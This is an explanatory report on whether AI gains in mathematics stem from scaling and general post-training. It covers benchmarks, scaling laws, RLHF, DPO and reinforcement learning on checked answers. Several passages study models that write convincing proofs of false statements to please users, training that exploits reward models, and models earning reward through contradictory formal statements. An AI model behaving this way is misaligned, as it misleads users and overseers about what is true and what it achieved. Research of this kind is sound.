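# Is AI progress in mathematics driven by scaling and post-training, and did early experiments make AI-assisted proof likely?

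## What is being claimed about AI and mathematics, and what would show it to be true?

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as Claude and OpenAI's ChatGPT, have become good at mathematics very quickly. Around 2023 they still struggled with word problems for ten-year-olds. In October 2026 OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* presented a broad range of new results on open problems, all from one internal model.

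One explanation for AI's progress in mathematics is that companies built ever larger general-purpose models and put them through a standard sequence of training, which improved their mathematics along with their programming, translation and much else. On this view, little of the progress came from work specific to mathematics. People who hold this view usually add that experiments on large models between 2020 and 2022 already suggested this would happen.

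### Models, training and scale

A language model is a program that takes text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or fragment of a word) that could come next. It writes an answer by picking a likely token, adding it to the text and repeating. It calculates the probabilities using its parameters, which are billions of adjustable numbers.

Training sets those numbers, which start out random. It runs the model on a passage of real text, compares the model's prediction with the token that follows, and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. Nobody writes in a rule for long division or proof by contradiction. OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki wrote in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that AI is "grown more than designed".

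"Scale" covers the number of parameters, the amount of training data (counted in tokens) and the computation used in training. Computation grows roughly as parameters times tokens, so doubling both requires about four times as much computation.

In the first stage, called pretraining, the model learns to predict text from a very large body of writing. Developers then train it to follow instructions, to give answers that people prefer, and to solve problems whose answers a computer can check. For the last of these they use reinforcement learning, in which the model makes attempts and training strengthens whatever led to success. In this report, "the pipeline" means the whole sequence, and "post-training" means everything after pretraining.

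### Answers, proofs and proof assistants

The question "What is the sum of the first 100 odd numbers?" has a final answer, 10,000, which a program can mark just by comparing it with an answer key. Someone who noticed that 1 = 1², 1 + 3 = 2² and 1 + 3 + 5 = 3², and guessed that the pattern continues, would get full marks.

If the task changes to "Show that the first *n* odd numbers always add up to *n*²," examples are no longer enough, because a proof has to cover every *n*. One proof starts with *n* = 1, where the statement is true. If the first *n* odd numbers add up to *n*², then adding the next one, 2*n* + 1, gives *n*² + 2*n* + 1, which is (*n* + 1)². The statement therefore holds for every *n*.

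That is an informal proof, written in ordinary language for a reader who fills in small gaps. Most mathematics is written this way, and judging it takes an expert. A formal proof is the same argument in a language precise enough for a computer to follow. Software called a proof assistant checks it, and the most important one here is Lean. The author writes both the theorem and the argument in Lean's language, and a small core program accepts a step only if it follows from the axioms and earlier steps by fixed rules. Even rewriting *n*² + 2*n* + 1 as (*n* + 1)² needs a derivation, though automatic routines supply many of that kind. People then only have to judge whether the formal statement expresses the theorem they had in mind.

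Writing formal proofs used to be slow work for specialists. Language models now do much of it, a process called autoformalization. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the new models formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours.

These distinctions matter for training as well as testing. Reinforcement learning needs a verifier, meaning anything that can decide whether an attempt is right. An answer key can verify final answers, and Lean can verify proofs written in it. Informal proofs have no comparably easy check, which is one reason models learned to produce them later.

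### How far the scores have moved

Researchers follow progress through benchmarks, fixed sets of problems on which they can compare models. Four of them give the outline:

- GSM8K consists of grade-school word problems with a number as the answer. Companies still reported it with every new model in 2024, the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown recalls in Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*.
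- MATH consists of competition problems, again with final answers. By Brown's account it was the standard test only for a short time before models outgrew it too.
- The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) gives the world's best high-school students six problems over two days and requires full proofs. In July 2025 an experimental OpenAI model scored 35 of 42 points, the minimum for a gold medal, and a Google DeepMind system got the same score, according to Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* (2025).
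- FrontierMath consists of 338 original problems by professional mathematicians, with final answers. On its hardest part, Tier 4, the best reported score is about 98%.

Epoch AI, the research organisation that runs the FrontierMath benchmark, explains how it is marked in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. The model may reason and run Python code, within a limit of a million tokens, and must then submit a short program that returns its answer. The answer is either right or wrong, and nobody grades the reasoning. A high score on FrontierMath is therefore not direct evidence that a model can write a proof, even though the problems are hard.

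Scores on FrontierMath Tier 4 have risen steeply. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro solved 13% of the problems, and its *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that the successor, GPT-5.2 Pro, solved 31%. In June 2026 Epoch AI issued a corrected version after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. It repaired 12 of the 50 Tier 4 problems and dropped 7. On the corrected version, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached 88% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 about 75%, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. The repair explains some of this later jump but can't explain most of it. With 19 faulty problems, even a perfect mathematician might have scored little more than 60% on the old set.

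OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and its president declared "the AGI era" (AGI is artificial general intelligence), as Franzen reported in *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (2026). OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the model's Tier 4 score as 98%, or 97.6% in the detailed results, compared with 87.8% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 83.0% for OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Two of the 43 problems are public and normally don't count, and solving 40 of the other 41 would give 97.6%.

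OpenAI ran this test itself. It also paid for the development of FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it, which could give its models an unfair advantage. But in the one available check, GPT-5.2 Pro did worse on the problems OpenAI had access to, solving 5 of 28, than on those Epoch AI had held back, where it solved 10 of 20.

A test with about one problem left to solve can hardly rank newer models such as GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. Epoch AI has already moved to a new test. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Burnham, 2026) presents 68 questions in the tradition of the mathematician Paul Erdős, all stated in Lean and still open in August 2026. A system must prove or disprove them on a fixed budget.

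OpenAI credits GPT-6 Astra to years of research and "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment". The list doesn't include mathematics, as we would expect if the general-pipeline view were right, but a launch announcement is weak evidence about causes. Retraining the same model with one ingredient removed would provide stronger evidence.

### Three claims in one

The view that general training produced mathematical ability bundles together three claims, and evidence for one of them often passes for evidence for the others:

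- (a) Cause: the general pipeline accounts for most of the progress.
- (b) Foreseeability: early experiments made AI-assisted proof likely.
- (c) No separate bet: the progress did not need a dedicated mathematics programme.

Pachocki's essay contains a version of all three. He writes that increasing computational power drives progress in machine intelligence, and he sees new algorithms largely as discoveries made in the course of scaling. He dates OpenAI's confidence in training reasoning models (models that work through a problem at length before answering) to results from mid-2023. He says OpenAI could make its models better at mathematics research "with additional focus" but does not prioritize this, because automating AI research seems more urgent. Few people know more about how these models were developed, but he leads research at a company that based its strategy on scaling, so his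 account is not enough to establish the claims.

The causal claim is about how much of AI's progress in mathematics comes from scaling and post-training. It would gain support if mathematics scores rose in step with scale and general post-training while the share of mathematics in training stayed the same. Big jumps that coincided with new mathematical data or tools would weaken it.

Foreseeability depends on what the evidence supported at the time, not on what people believed. Surprise is only weak evidence against it, since people can miss a trend in the data. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* reports that few mathematicians had expected the 2025 Olympiad result so soon. Inside OpenAI, about two months before the competition, a colleague told Brown there was "really no chance" of gold and said he would take two-to-one odds against it. An investor at Sequoia, however,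 remembers an IMO gold medal on the slides that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, showed when raising money in 2021. But a slide for investors states an ambition, which is not enough to show that the evidence at the time made success likely. Pachocki's date of mid-2023 also weakens the claim, since it falls after the early experiments.

The no-separate-bet claim is that dedicated mathematical work wasn't needed, meaning that the progress would have come without it. Companies did do such work. Google DeepMind has tried to solve mathematical problems with AI since 2018, as its vice president of science told Quanta Magazine, and Alex Wei, who led the Olympiad effort at OpenAI, belonged to a team there called MathGen. The best evidence for the claim would be a company that made no special effort in mathematics and made as much progress as those that did.

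The Olympiad project shows that one of these claims can be true when another is false. The core team was three people, the final push lasted about two months, and they deliberately chose methods that would work outside mathematics. That fits the cause claim, but colleagues doubted the result until shortly before it happened, so a general method can succeed even when success didn't look likely. The project also casts doubt on the no-separate-bet claim. Wei's technique helped with tasks that are hard to verify, such as informal proofs, and his teammate Sheryl Hsu told Scientific American that OpenAI was now applying the project's methods beyond mathematics. If people working on mathematics invented part of the pipeline, the pipeline may have caused the progress and a bet on mathematics may still have been necessary.

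Other combinations are possible. If the early experiments made AI proofs likely, but the proofs themselves depended mostly on specially written mathematical data, then (b) would hold and (a) would fail. If general models got their results mainly by using enormous amounts of computation while answering, (c) could hold without (a).

### The rival explanations

The closest rival explanation is that developers trained their models on unusual amounts of mathematics and rewarded them for getting it right. Finding two models with equal general ability but very different mathematical ability would favour this explanation over the thesis. Epoch AI's *AI in math* gives slight evidence of this kind. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a general index and separate indexes for mathematics and software engineering. GPT-6 Astra scores 166 in general, 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering.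 Claude Fable 5.1 scores 164 in general but leads in software engineering with 167. Earlier Claude models also did worse at mathematics than their general level would suggest. General ability evidently doesn't completely determine mathematical ability, and companies' priorities are a natural explanation. But the differences are only a few points, and the indexes otherwise move together.

Another possible driver of progress is the specialised prover, a system built only to prove theorems, usually in Lean. If specialised provers were driving progress, they should solve problems that general models cannot solve with the same computation, or general models should improve mainly after borrowing their methods. OpenAI's Olympiad model worked in ordinary language without Lean, so a gold-medal score did not require a specialised prover. But when Brown was asked whether the result meant that informal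 reasoning could match or surpass formal verification, he said no, and added that narrow AI can far surpass general AI in certain domains.

Another possible driver is test-time compute, the computation used in answering rather than training, whether through longer thinking, more attempts, or several copies of a model working together. It is hard to separate from the pipeline because models learn to use long thinking partly through reinforcement learning. *A Survey on Large Language Models for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) treats it alongside fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as a way to improve mathematical reasoning. An old model with a large test-time budget doing as well as a new model with a small one would be evidence that test-time compute contributes to progress.

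First Proof (2026), a non-profit that tests AI systems on research-level proofs, came close to running that comparison in October 2026. GPT-6 Astra by itself solved 7 of 10 problems for $36. With a scaffold (a program that splits up the work, calls the model many times and checks the results), it solved 9 for $1,888, more than fifty times the price. In the previous round, an older OpenAI model solved 5 problems by itself and 7 with the same scaffold, which cost $3,200. The new model by itself therefore matched the old model with the scaffold at about a ninetieth of the cost, though on different problems. A system built on a weaker model, Kimi K3, cost about $2,000 to run, and all its answers contained major errors. Ten problems a round is very few, but these results suggest that extra computation at answering time improves a good model's results and does not make up for a poor model.

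The remaining rival explanation is human guidance: mathematicians choose the question, supply ideas and discard the errors, and the AI gets the credit. Ernest Ryu's work at the University of California, Los Angeles, as Quanta Magazine describes it, fits this explanation well. In October 2025, Ryu used ChatGPT on a question about an optimization method that had been open for 42 years. The model kept producing wrong proofs that contained useful steps. Ryu checked each proof, kept the correct parts and gave them back to the model. After about 12 hours of work over three days, he had a proof of a simplified version, and the full result took a few more days. This is AI-assisted proof in the sense of claim (b), but it is weak evidence of what the model could have done alone.

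AI systems' success did not drop sharply without human guidance in the First Proof test, which gave each system 24 hours with no human input. This suggests that guidance doesn't account for most of their success. However, people chose the problems, and they chose ones they knew had a solution of at most 12 pages. A mathematician working on an open question doesn't know whether such a solution exists.

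## What do pretraining, instruction tuning and preference tuning each add?

Whether the general pipeline explains AI's progress in mathematics depends on what each stage does. The leading companies rarely publish scores from partway through training, so the best evidence of each stage's effect comes from smaller, open models. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) released the data, code and intermediate versions of a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, along with test scores from each stage. The largest has 32 billion parameters and is well behind today's leading models, but it went through the usual stages in the usual order. Training it took about 56 days, including 47 for pretraining and two short follow-up stages.

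### Pretraining

Olmo 3's pretraining data came to about 5.5 trillion tokens, mostly text from the web, with academic papers among it. For a text of *T* tokens, the loss on next-token prediction, which training tries to make as small as possible, is

*L* = −(1/*T*) × Σ ln *p*(*x*ₜ | *x*₁, …, *x*ₜ₋₁)

Here *p* is the probability that the model gave to the token *x*ₜ after reading everything before it, and the sum runs over all the tokens in the text. A model that gave every token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero. *A Survey on Large Language Models for Mathematical Reasoning* describes minimising this loss as maximising the log-probability of the training text.

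Suppose the text contains these two lines of algebra:

*x*² − 5*x* + 6 = 0

(*x* − 2)(*x* − 3) = 0

The model is given the text up to "(*x* − 2)(*x* −" and has to predict the next token, which is 3. If it has only learned what derivations look like, it gives each digit from 1 to 9 a probability of 1/9, and its loss on this token is −ln(1/9), or 2.20. If it has learned that the two numbers must multiply to 6, it might give 3 a probability of 0.95, for a loss of 0.05. Training therefore pushes the parameters towards whatever calculation produces the 3.

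Even a perfect mathematician could give the 2 a probability of only about one half, for a loss of 0.69, because the author could just as well have written (*x* − 3)(*x* − 2). Training cannot remove the part of the loss that comes from choices like this one.

Pretraining has two weaknesses as a way to teach a model mathematics. It trains the model to predict whatever the author wrote next, including mistakes. Finished mathematics also usually leaves out the scratch work, so the model gets much more practice at producing the next line than at working out how to reach it.

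As models and their training grow, the loss falls in a regular way, which researchers describe with a formula called a scaling law:

*L*(*C*) = *E* + *A*/*C*ᵅ

*C* is the computation used in training and *E* is the irreducible loss, the part that comes from the unpredictability of the text itself. *A* and α are constants that researchers fit to small training runs. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) credits the classic versions to Kaplan and colleagues in 2020 and Hoffmann and colleagues in 2022. A more detailed version has separate terms for the number of parameters, *N*, and the number of training tokens, *D*:

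*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*ᵅ + *B*/*D*ᵝ

If only the model grows, the data term stays where it is, so developers usually increase both.

The returns diminish quickly. If α were 0.05, ten times as much computation would remove about 11% of the reducible loss, and halving that loss would take about a million times as much. But the curve is regular enough that a company can estimate an expensive model's loss from a series of cheap ones before paying to train it.

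### From loss to test scores

A lower loss doesn't necessarily mean a better mathematics score. The loss is an average over all kinds of text, and mathematics is a small part of that text, so the loss can fall without the model getting any better at algebra.

All-or-nothing marking can also make steady improvement in individual steps look like a sudden leap in the score. Suppose a solution takes 20 steps and one error spoils the answer. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time will solve 12% of such problems, rising to 36% at 95% and 82% at 99%. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) summarises the debate that such leaps started about "emergent" abilities. Some researchers think all-or-nothing marking creates the leaps, and others think they are real breaks that occur once the loss falls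 below some threshold. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* adds that many tests count only the model's top choice, which can flip from wrong to right at a single point even if the probabilities change gradually.

Researchers have often called benchmark scores too noisy to forecast for these reasons. Krajewski and colleagues, who work at Apple, disagree. They trained models of up to 17 billion parameters in 130 experiments and found that a simple formula describes the share of questions answered correctly, *Q*:

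−ln *Q* = *A*/*C*ᵅ

The formula has no irreducible term because they assume that a model with unlimited computation would get everything right. They chose it because it fitted the data, and they don't explain why it does. The 20-step example suggests one possible reason. If the chance of completing a solution is *p*²⁰, then −ln *Q* is 20 times the loss per step, so if the loss per step follows a power law, −ln *Q* does too.

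They fitted the formula to their smaller models and used it to predict the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much computation. Across twelve benchmarks, the predictions were off by 2.0 percentage points on average. The usual method, which predicts the loss first and then the score from the loss, had errors about three times as large. The largest absolute error was in mathematics, at 5.6 points on the grade-school problems of GSM8K. This is good evidence that scores can follow scale smoothly, but 6.7 times is a short extrapolation, and the formula only covers models without post-training.

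At least for models of this size, the gains in mathematics from scale also depended on having enough mathematics in the training data. In Krajewski and colleagues' main experiments, 10% of the training data was worked mathematics and another 15% was code. When they trained models only on C4, a collection of general web text, performance on general questions still rose with scale, but performance on mathematics and code stayed at chance.

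Olmo 3 gives a similar impression. After pretraining, the 32-billion-parameter model averaged 48.4 on a group of mathematics tests. The developers then added a short stage called midtraining, which used less than 4% as many tokens as pretraining, with data selected to strengthen mathematics, code and general knowledge. The average rose to 69.7, though a later stage that taught the model to handle long documents lowered it to 61.4. The midtraining data deliberately included instructions and long worked reasoning, so the base model had already seen much of what post-training teaches before post-training began, which makes it harder to divide the credit between stages.

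### Instruction tuning

A base model continues text. Given "Solve *x*² − 5*x* + 6 = 0", it may write the solution, but it may also write another exercise, such as "Solve *x*² − 7*x* + 12 = 0", because textbooks often list exercises one after another. Instruction tuning trains it to answer requests.

The data are pairs of a request and a good response, which people write or a stronger model generates. The objective is the same as in pretraining, except that only the response counts towards the loss. For a request *x* and a response *y*, training minimises

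−Σ ln *p*(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ₋₁)

Instruction tuning and preference tuning train the model to write responses to requests, but not the requests themselves. Neither adds pretraining computation, but *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that they can still change benchmark scores substantially.

For mathematics, the important examples are worked solutions. A model does a limited amount of calculation for each token, so it may fail to multiply 17 by 24 in one go. If it first writes 17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 68, it can read those results when predicting the next tokens and only has to add them. Steps written out before the final answer are called a chain of thought. Base models can produce one too, and a prompt such as "Let's think step by step" often gets them to, but whether they do depends on the wording. After training on thousands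 of worked solutions, a model writes out the steps of a mathematics problem by default.

Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured the effect in *Beyond Compression* by training the base version of Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba, on about 45,000 competition problems with long worked solutions. They then tested it on problems from the AIME, an American high-school contest with whole-number answers, and the AMC, an easier contest. They also tested it on reworded and translated versions of the problems, and on versions with different numbers.

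The trained model was much more consistent. In 48 attempts at the same problem, the base model gave 26 different final answers on average, and the trained model gave 8. The researchers also presented each problem in three wordings, with 16 attempts at each. Of the problems that the base model solved in at least one wording, it failed to solve 51% in another. Training reduced this to 23%.

The trained model also solved problems that the base model had not. In 224 attempts per problem, spread over all the versions of each problem, the base model found the answer to 47% of the AIME problems at least once, and the trained model found it for 77%. The base model already solved all the easier AMC problems at least once, so training could not improve that result. Training on worked solutions therefore did more than make existing ability reliable, at least on the harder problems.

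Instruction tuning deserves only part of the credit for this. The training took about 14 hours on 16 processors, which is tiny next to pretraining, so the model must have already had most of its mathematical knowledge. The worked solutions came from DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model that had learned to reason through reinforcement learning. Part of the improvement therefore came from copying what a later stage of training had achieved in another model. People could write such solutions too, but they would be slow to produce tens of thousands of them with every false start included.

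After instruction tuning, the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 reasoning model scored 66.2% on the 2025 AIME and 95.6% on MATH. Ettinger and colleagues used different tests for the base model, so we can't subtract its scores from these to find what instruction tuning added. The instruction-tuning data included long synthetic reasoning, as in the Qwen experiment.

### Preference tuning

Many requests have no single good response to copy, but people can still tell which of two responses they like better. Preference tuning uses these judgments. Its best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), has two steps.

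The developers first collect comparisons. People see two responses to the same request and choose one. A second network, the reward model, learns to give each response a score *r* that agrees with those choices. The usual assumption is that the probability of someone preferring response *a* to response *b* is

1 / (1 + e^−(*r*ₐ − *r*_b))

When two responses have equal scores, people are equally likely to prefer either one. If one scores two points higher, people should prefer it about 88% of the time.

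In the second step, the language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. Left to itself, this process would find odd responses that the reward model overrates. The objective therefore includes a penalty for moving away from the model that training started with:

average reward − β × divergence from the starting model

The divergence is the average of ln(*p*_new/*p*_start) over the new model's own responses. It is zero if nothing has changed and grows as the new model gives more probability to responses that the starting model would rarely have written. A large β keeps the new model close to the starting model.

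The exact solution to this objective multiplies each response's old probability by e^(*r*/β), then rescales the probabilities so that they total 1. Suppose the starting model writes a correct solution to some problem 20% of the time and a flawed one 80% of the time. If the reward model scores the correct solution one point higher and β is 0.5, the correct solution rises to about 65%. If the reward model instead scores the flawed solution one point higher, the correct solution falls to about 3%. In both cases, training shifts probability between responses that the starting model could already write, and the direction depends on whether the reward model scores good mathematics above bad.

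Early evidence suggested that preference tuning did little for ability and could even reduce it. In 2022 OpenAI published *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, on InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. People liked its responses much better than the original GPT-3's, but RLHF lowered its scores on several public tests of reading comprehension, common sense and translation. None of these tests was specifically about mathematics. OpenAI called the loss an "alignment tax" and reduced it by mixing ordinary pretraining into RLHF.

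OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* of 2023 has a more direct comparison. On the multiple-choice parts of a broad set of exams, the base model averaged 73.7% and the model after RLHF averaged 74.0%. RLHF no longer lowered scores, but it didn't noticeably raise them either. An average over many subjects could hide a change in mathematics, and multiple-choice questions don't test whether a model can write a proof.

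Newer models show a small gain from preference tuning. Olmo 3's developers used direct preference optimization (DPO), which reaches the same kind of solution from pairs of responses without training a separate reward model. They constructed each pair to contrast a better response with a worse one. The model's score rose from 66.2% to 70.7% on the 2025 AIME, and from 95.6% to 95.9% on MATH, where there was little room to improve. Reinforcement learning then raised the AIME score to 72.5%, and a longer run raised it to 78.1%. Ettinger and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning achieved more after DPO than directly after instruction tuning, so DPO may also help indirectly. But constructing pairs to teach reasoning is quite different from asking people which response they like, so the result is better evidence about the choice of data than about human preferences.

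*Sequent-Prover* (2026) compares the stages on formal reasoning problems whose solutions a program can check. A 4-billion-parameter model solved 7,213 problems at least once both before and after DPO, another 25 only after, and 8 only before. DPO more consistently improved reliability and the quality of the written reasoning. In a larger version of the model, it raised the share of verified correct responses by about 5 percentage points.

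Preference tuning, then, contributes little to mathematical ability, though it may still affect how far a mathematician can trust the results.

### Proofs of false statements

Mathematicians exploring a question often try to prove statements that turn out to be false. A useful assistant would notice this, though language models often write a convincing but invalid proof instead. This is a form of sycophancy, the tendency to go along with whatever the user seems to believe.

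Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev (2025) built *BrokenMath* to test whether language models go along with false mathematical statements. They took problems from competitions held in 2025, had a language model change each one into a plausible falsehood, and had a former Olympiad medallist check and refine the results. For example, the task in one problem from the USA Mathematical Olympiad is to prove that a certain polynomial has a nonreal root, and in the altered version it is to prove that all the roots are real. The test has 504 problems. GPT-5 went along with the false statement 29% of the time, the lowest rate among the ten models tested. DeepSeek-V3.1 did so 70% of the time, although it was one of the better models at solving the original problems.

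RLHF is an obvious possible cause. Petrov and colleagues cite Sharma and colleagues, who found that human feedback and reward models favour persuasive responses over truthful ones. A complete, confident proof looks more helpful than an objection, especially to someone who can't check the proof. In the objective above, this is the case where the reward model gives the flawed response the higher score.

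But *BrokenMath* tested finished models without comparing them to versions from before preference tuning, so it can't show which stage was responsible. Some of the failures came from lack of ability. On proof problems, GPT-5 accepted 22% of the false statements when it could solve the original problem and 48% when it couldn't. Habit explains some of the others, because telling DeepSeek-V3.1 to check the statement before trying to prove it reduced its rate of false proofs by 34 percentage points without adding to its mathematical knowledge. Further supervised training on good responses helped Qwen3-4B much less, reducing its rate from 55.6% to 51.0%.

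Results from 2026 show that models that are very good at mathematics can still have this problem, and that the problem can then lessen quickly. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) presents a similar test, BrokenArXiv, which uses altered claims from recent research papers. A model passes if its answer identifies the claim as false or states that the model can't prove it. The table compares the scores with those on the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, where models had to prove true statements.

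| Model | Olympiad proofs | False research claims not "proved" |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98.2% | 71.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 95.2% | 37.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74.4% | 16.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47.0% | 4.5% |

The models rank in the same order on both tests, so skill at competition proofs probably helps on BrokenArXiv. But from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, the Olympiad score rose by 3 points and the BrokenArXiv score by 34. Olympiad scores were already near the maximum, which exaggerates the contrast, but something other than skill at competition proofs had probably changed as well.

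Cheng, Dai and Sun (2026) argue in *Euston* that reasoning models spend so long being rewarded for producing solutions that they produce one even when none exists. If so, the cause is reinforcement learning on solvable problems, and human preferences have little to do with it. To train the habit away, they gave an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model about 3,000 pairs of statements from research papers, one true and one altered to be false, and rewarded it for correctly judging whether a statement was true or false. Before this training, the model called false statements false no more often than it called true statements false. Afterwards, the difference was 27.5 percentage points. Supervised training on the same pairs produced a difference of only about 5 points, by their approximate figures.

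The model's AIME score fell from 69% to 65%, which could be due to chance, so learning to object to false statements didn't reduce its general ability much. But it wrongly rejected 51.5% of the true statements in the test, up from 38.5%. The experiment shows that changing the rewards can weaken the habit, but not that rewards for solving problems created it, because the experiment, like *BrokenMath*, started with a finished model.

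## How does reinforcement learning on checked answers work?

Reinforcement learning with verified rewards (RLVR) bases the reward on a check of whether the model's answer is right. In preference tuning, the reward comes instead from a model of what people like. RLVR doesn't require anyone to write solutions for the model to copy, so the model can train on any problem whose answer can be reliably checked.

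### One step of training

Suppose the question is "How many positive divisors does 360 have?" Since 360 = 2³ × 3² × 5, a divisor can contain between zero and three 2s, between zero and two 3s, and at most one 5. That gives 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 divisors. A training step on this question works like this:

1. The model writes eight solutions, which differ because it picks tokens at random according to their probabilities.
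2. The verifier compares each final answer with 24. Say two solutions pass and get a reward of 1, and the other six get 0. (Some may have multiplied 3 × 2 × 1, forgetting that a divisor can leave a prime out.)
3. The training program works out how much better or worse each solution did than the group as a whole.
4. It adjusts the model's parameters to make the two correct solutions more probable and the six wrong ones less probable.

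For the comparison in step 3, many developers use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a method that the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). It gives each solution a number called its advantage:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Here the mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. A correct solution gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433, or about +1.73, and a wrong one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433, or about −0.58. A correct solution changes the model more when correct solutions are rare. Its advantage would have been +2.65 if only one of the eight had been correct, but only +0.38 if seven had been.

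Leaving out some refinements, training then tries to increase the average of

advantage × ln *p*(solution | question)

The probability of a solution is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the update affects every token in it. A limit keeps the steps small. Once training has raised a token's probability by, say, 20% since the model wrote the solution, raising it further does not improve the training objective until the model writes new solutions. *DeepSeekMath* also kept preference tuning's penalty for moving away from the starting model. Many later recipes drop this penalty to let the model explore. Dropping it is less risky when answers are checked against a key, because 24 is still the right answer even if the model reaches it in an unusual way.

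Before GRPO, the usual method was proximal policy optimization (PPO), which used a second network, typically about as large as the model itself, to estimate the expected reward. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead, which saves the memory and computation that the second network needed.

Every token in a solution gets the same advantage, which is a crude way to assign credit. Training reinforces a pointless detour if the solution is correct, and discourages good lines if the solution goes wrong only in its last line. This works anyway because good steps turn up more often in solutions that pass, so over many attempts training reinforces them more than it discourages them. *DeepSeekMath* also tried giving a reward after each step, but that requires another model to grade the steps.

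### Why it depends on pretraining

If all eight solutions are wrong, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the question. When the model solves a problem with probability *p*, the chance that eight attempts include at least one success is

1 − (1 − *p*)⁸

This chance is about 57% if *p* is 10%, 8% if *p* is 1%, and 0.08% if *p* is 0.01%. In the last case, the model would write 10,000 solutions on average for each success. With a larger group, such as the 64 attempts per question that *DeepSeekMath* used, the chance rises to 47% for a *p* of 1% but only to 0.6% for a *p* of 0.01%.

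A network with random parameters, choosing among 100,000 possible tokens, would hit a particular two-token answer only about once in ten billion tries. Game-playing systems such as DeepMind's AlphaZero could start from random parameters because a board position allows few moves and every game has a result. For language, pretraining has to raise *p* enough for reinforcement learning to begin.

Problems that are too easy don't help either, since a group of eight correct solutions has no differences to learn from. The training method in *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) keeps only groups with at least one right and one wrong solution. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) discarded groups that were all right or all wrong, and permanently removed any problem once their model solved it at least 90% of the time. Both measures raised the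 model's eventual performance.

Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, measured how reinforcement learning depends on pretraining. They used chess, where experiments take little compute and a program can check every move. They pretrained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, then fine-tuned the models to write out possible continuations before moving, as a kind of chain of thought. Finally, they applied reinforcement learning on chess puzzles, with a reward of 1 if every move in the solution was right and 0 otherwise.

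The loss after pretraining predicted how well a model would do after a given amount of reinforcement learning. Models with longer pretraining also improved faster during reinforcement learning. The same pattern appeared in a much smaller test with a 1-billion-parameter language model pretrained on 10 billion to 200 billion tokens of mathematical text.

They also looked for the best way to divide a fixed amount of computation between pretraining and reinforcement learning. For a chess model with 20 million parameters, the best share for reinforcement learning was 5% of a small compute budget and 32% of a large one. It is best to pretrain first, until more pretraining would improve the model less than practice on puzzles would. Since each stage changes what the other can achieve, their contributions to the final score don't simply add up. This would be true even if reinforcement learning only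 made a base model's rare successes reliable, which *Primitives and Paths* (2026) describes as a prominent view of what it does.

### Verifiers and their failures

The model learns whatever the verifier rewards, including the verifier's mistakes. The three main kinds of verifier for mathematics are answer keys, proof assistants and other models.

Checking a final answer against a key is fast and takes little computation, but it doesn't test the reasoning, so a correct guess gets the same reward as a proof. The checking program also has to recognise a correct answer written differently from the key, such as √2/2 when the key has 1/√2. This is harder when the answer is a matrix or a piecewise function.

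In *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026) collected 168 answers of this kind on which a standard rule-based checker and OpenAI's o3 model disagreed. By human judgment, o3 was right in 94% of them. This doesn't give the checker's overall error rate, because the sample included only disputed cases. But when a checker rejects a correct answer, that answer can get a negative advantage, which trains the model away from good reasoning.

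Developers can avoid the problem by choosing questions whose answer is a number or a multiple-choice letter, but a model can work backwards from multiple-choice options. When Aggarwal and colleagues removed the options from a set of mathematics and engineering questions, o3's score fell from 69% to 63%, and the score of Qwen3-235B, a large model from Alibaba, fell from 69% to 56%. Some drop is expected because lucky guesses become much less likely, but the researchers also found Qwen making false assumptions that it had avoided when given the options.

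Proof assistants check the reasoning itself, so the main risk is a formal statement that doesn't match the intended theorem. In Lean, for example, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 equals 0, and a careless translation of a true theorem can be false. A translation may also contain assumptions that contradict each other. Anything follows from a contradiction, so the model can earn its reward by finding the contradiction instead of proving the intended theorem. Lean also rejects any proof with a gap, however small, so successes are rarer at the start of training.

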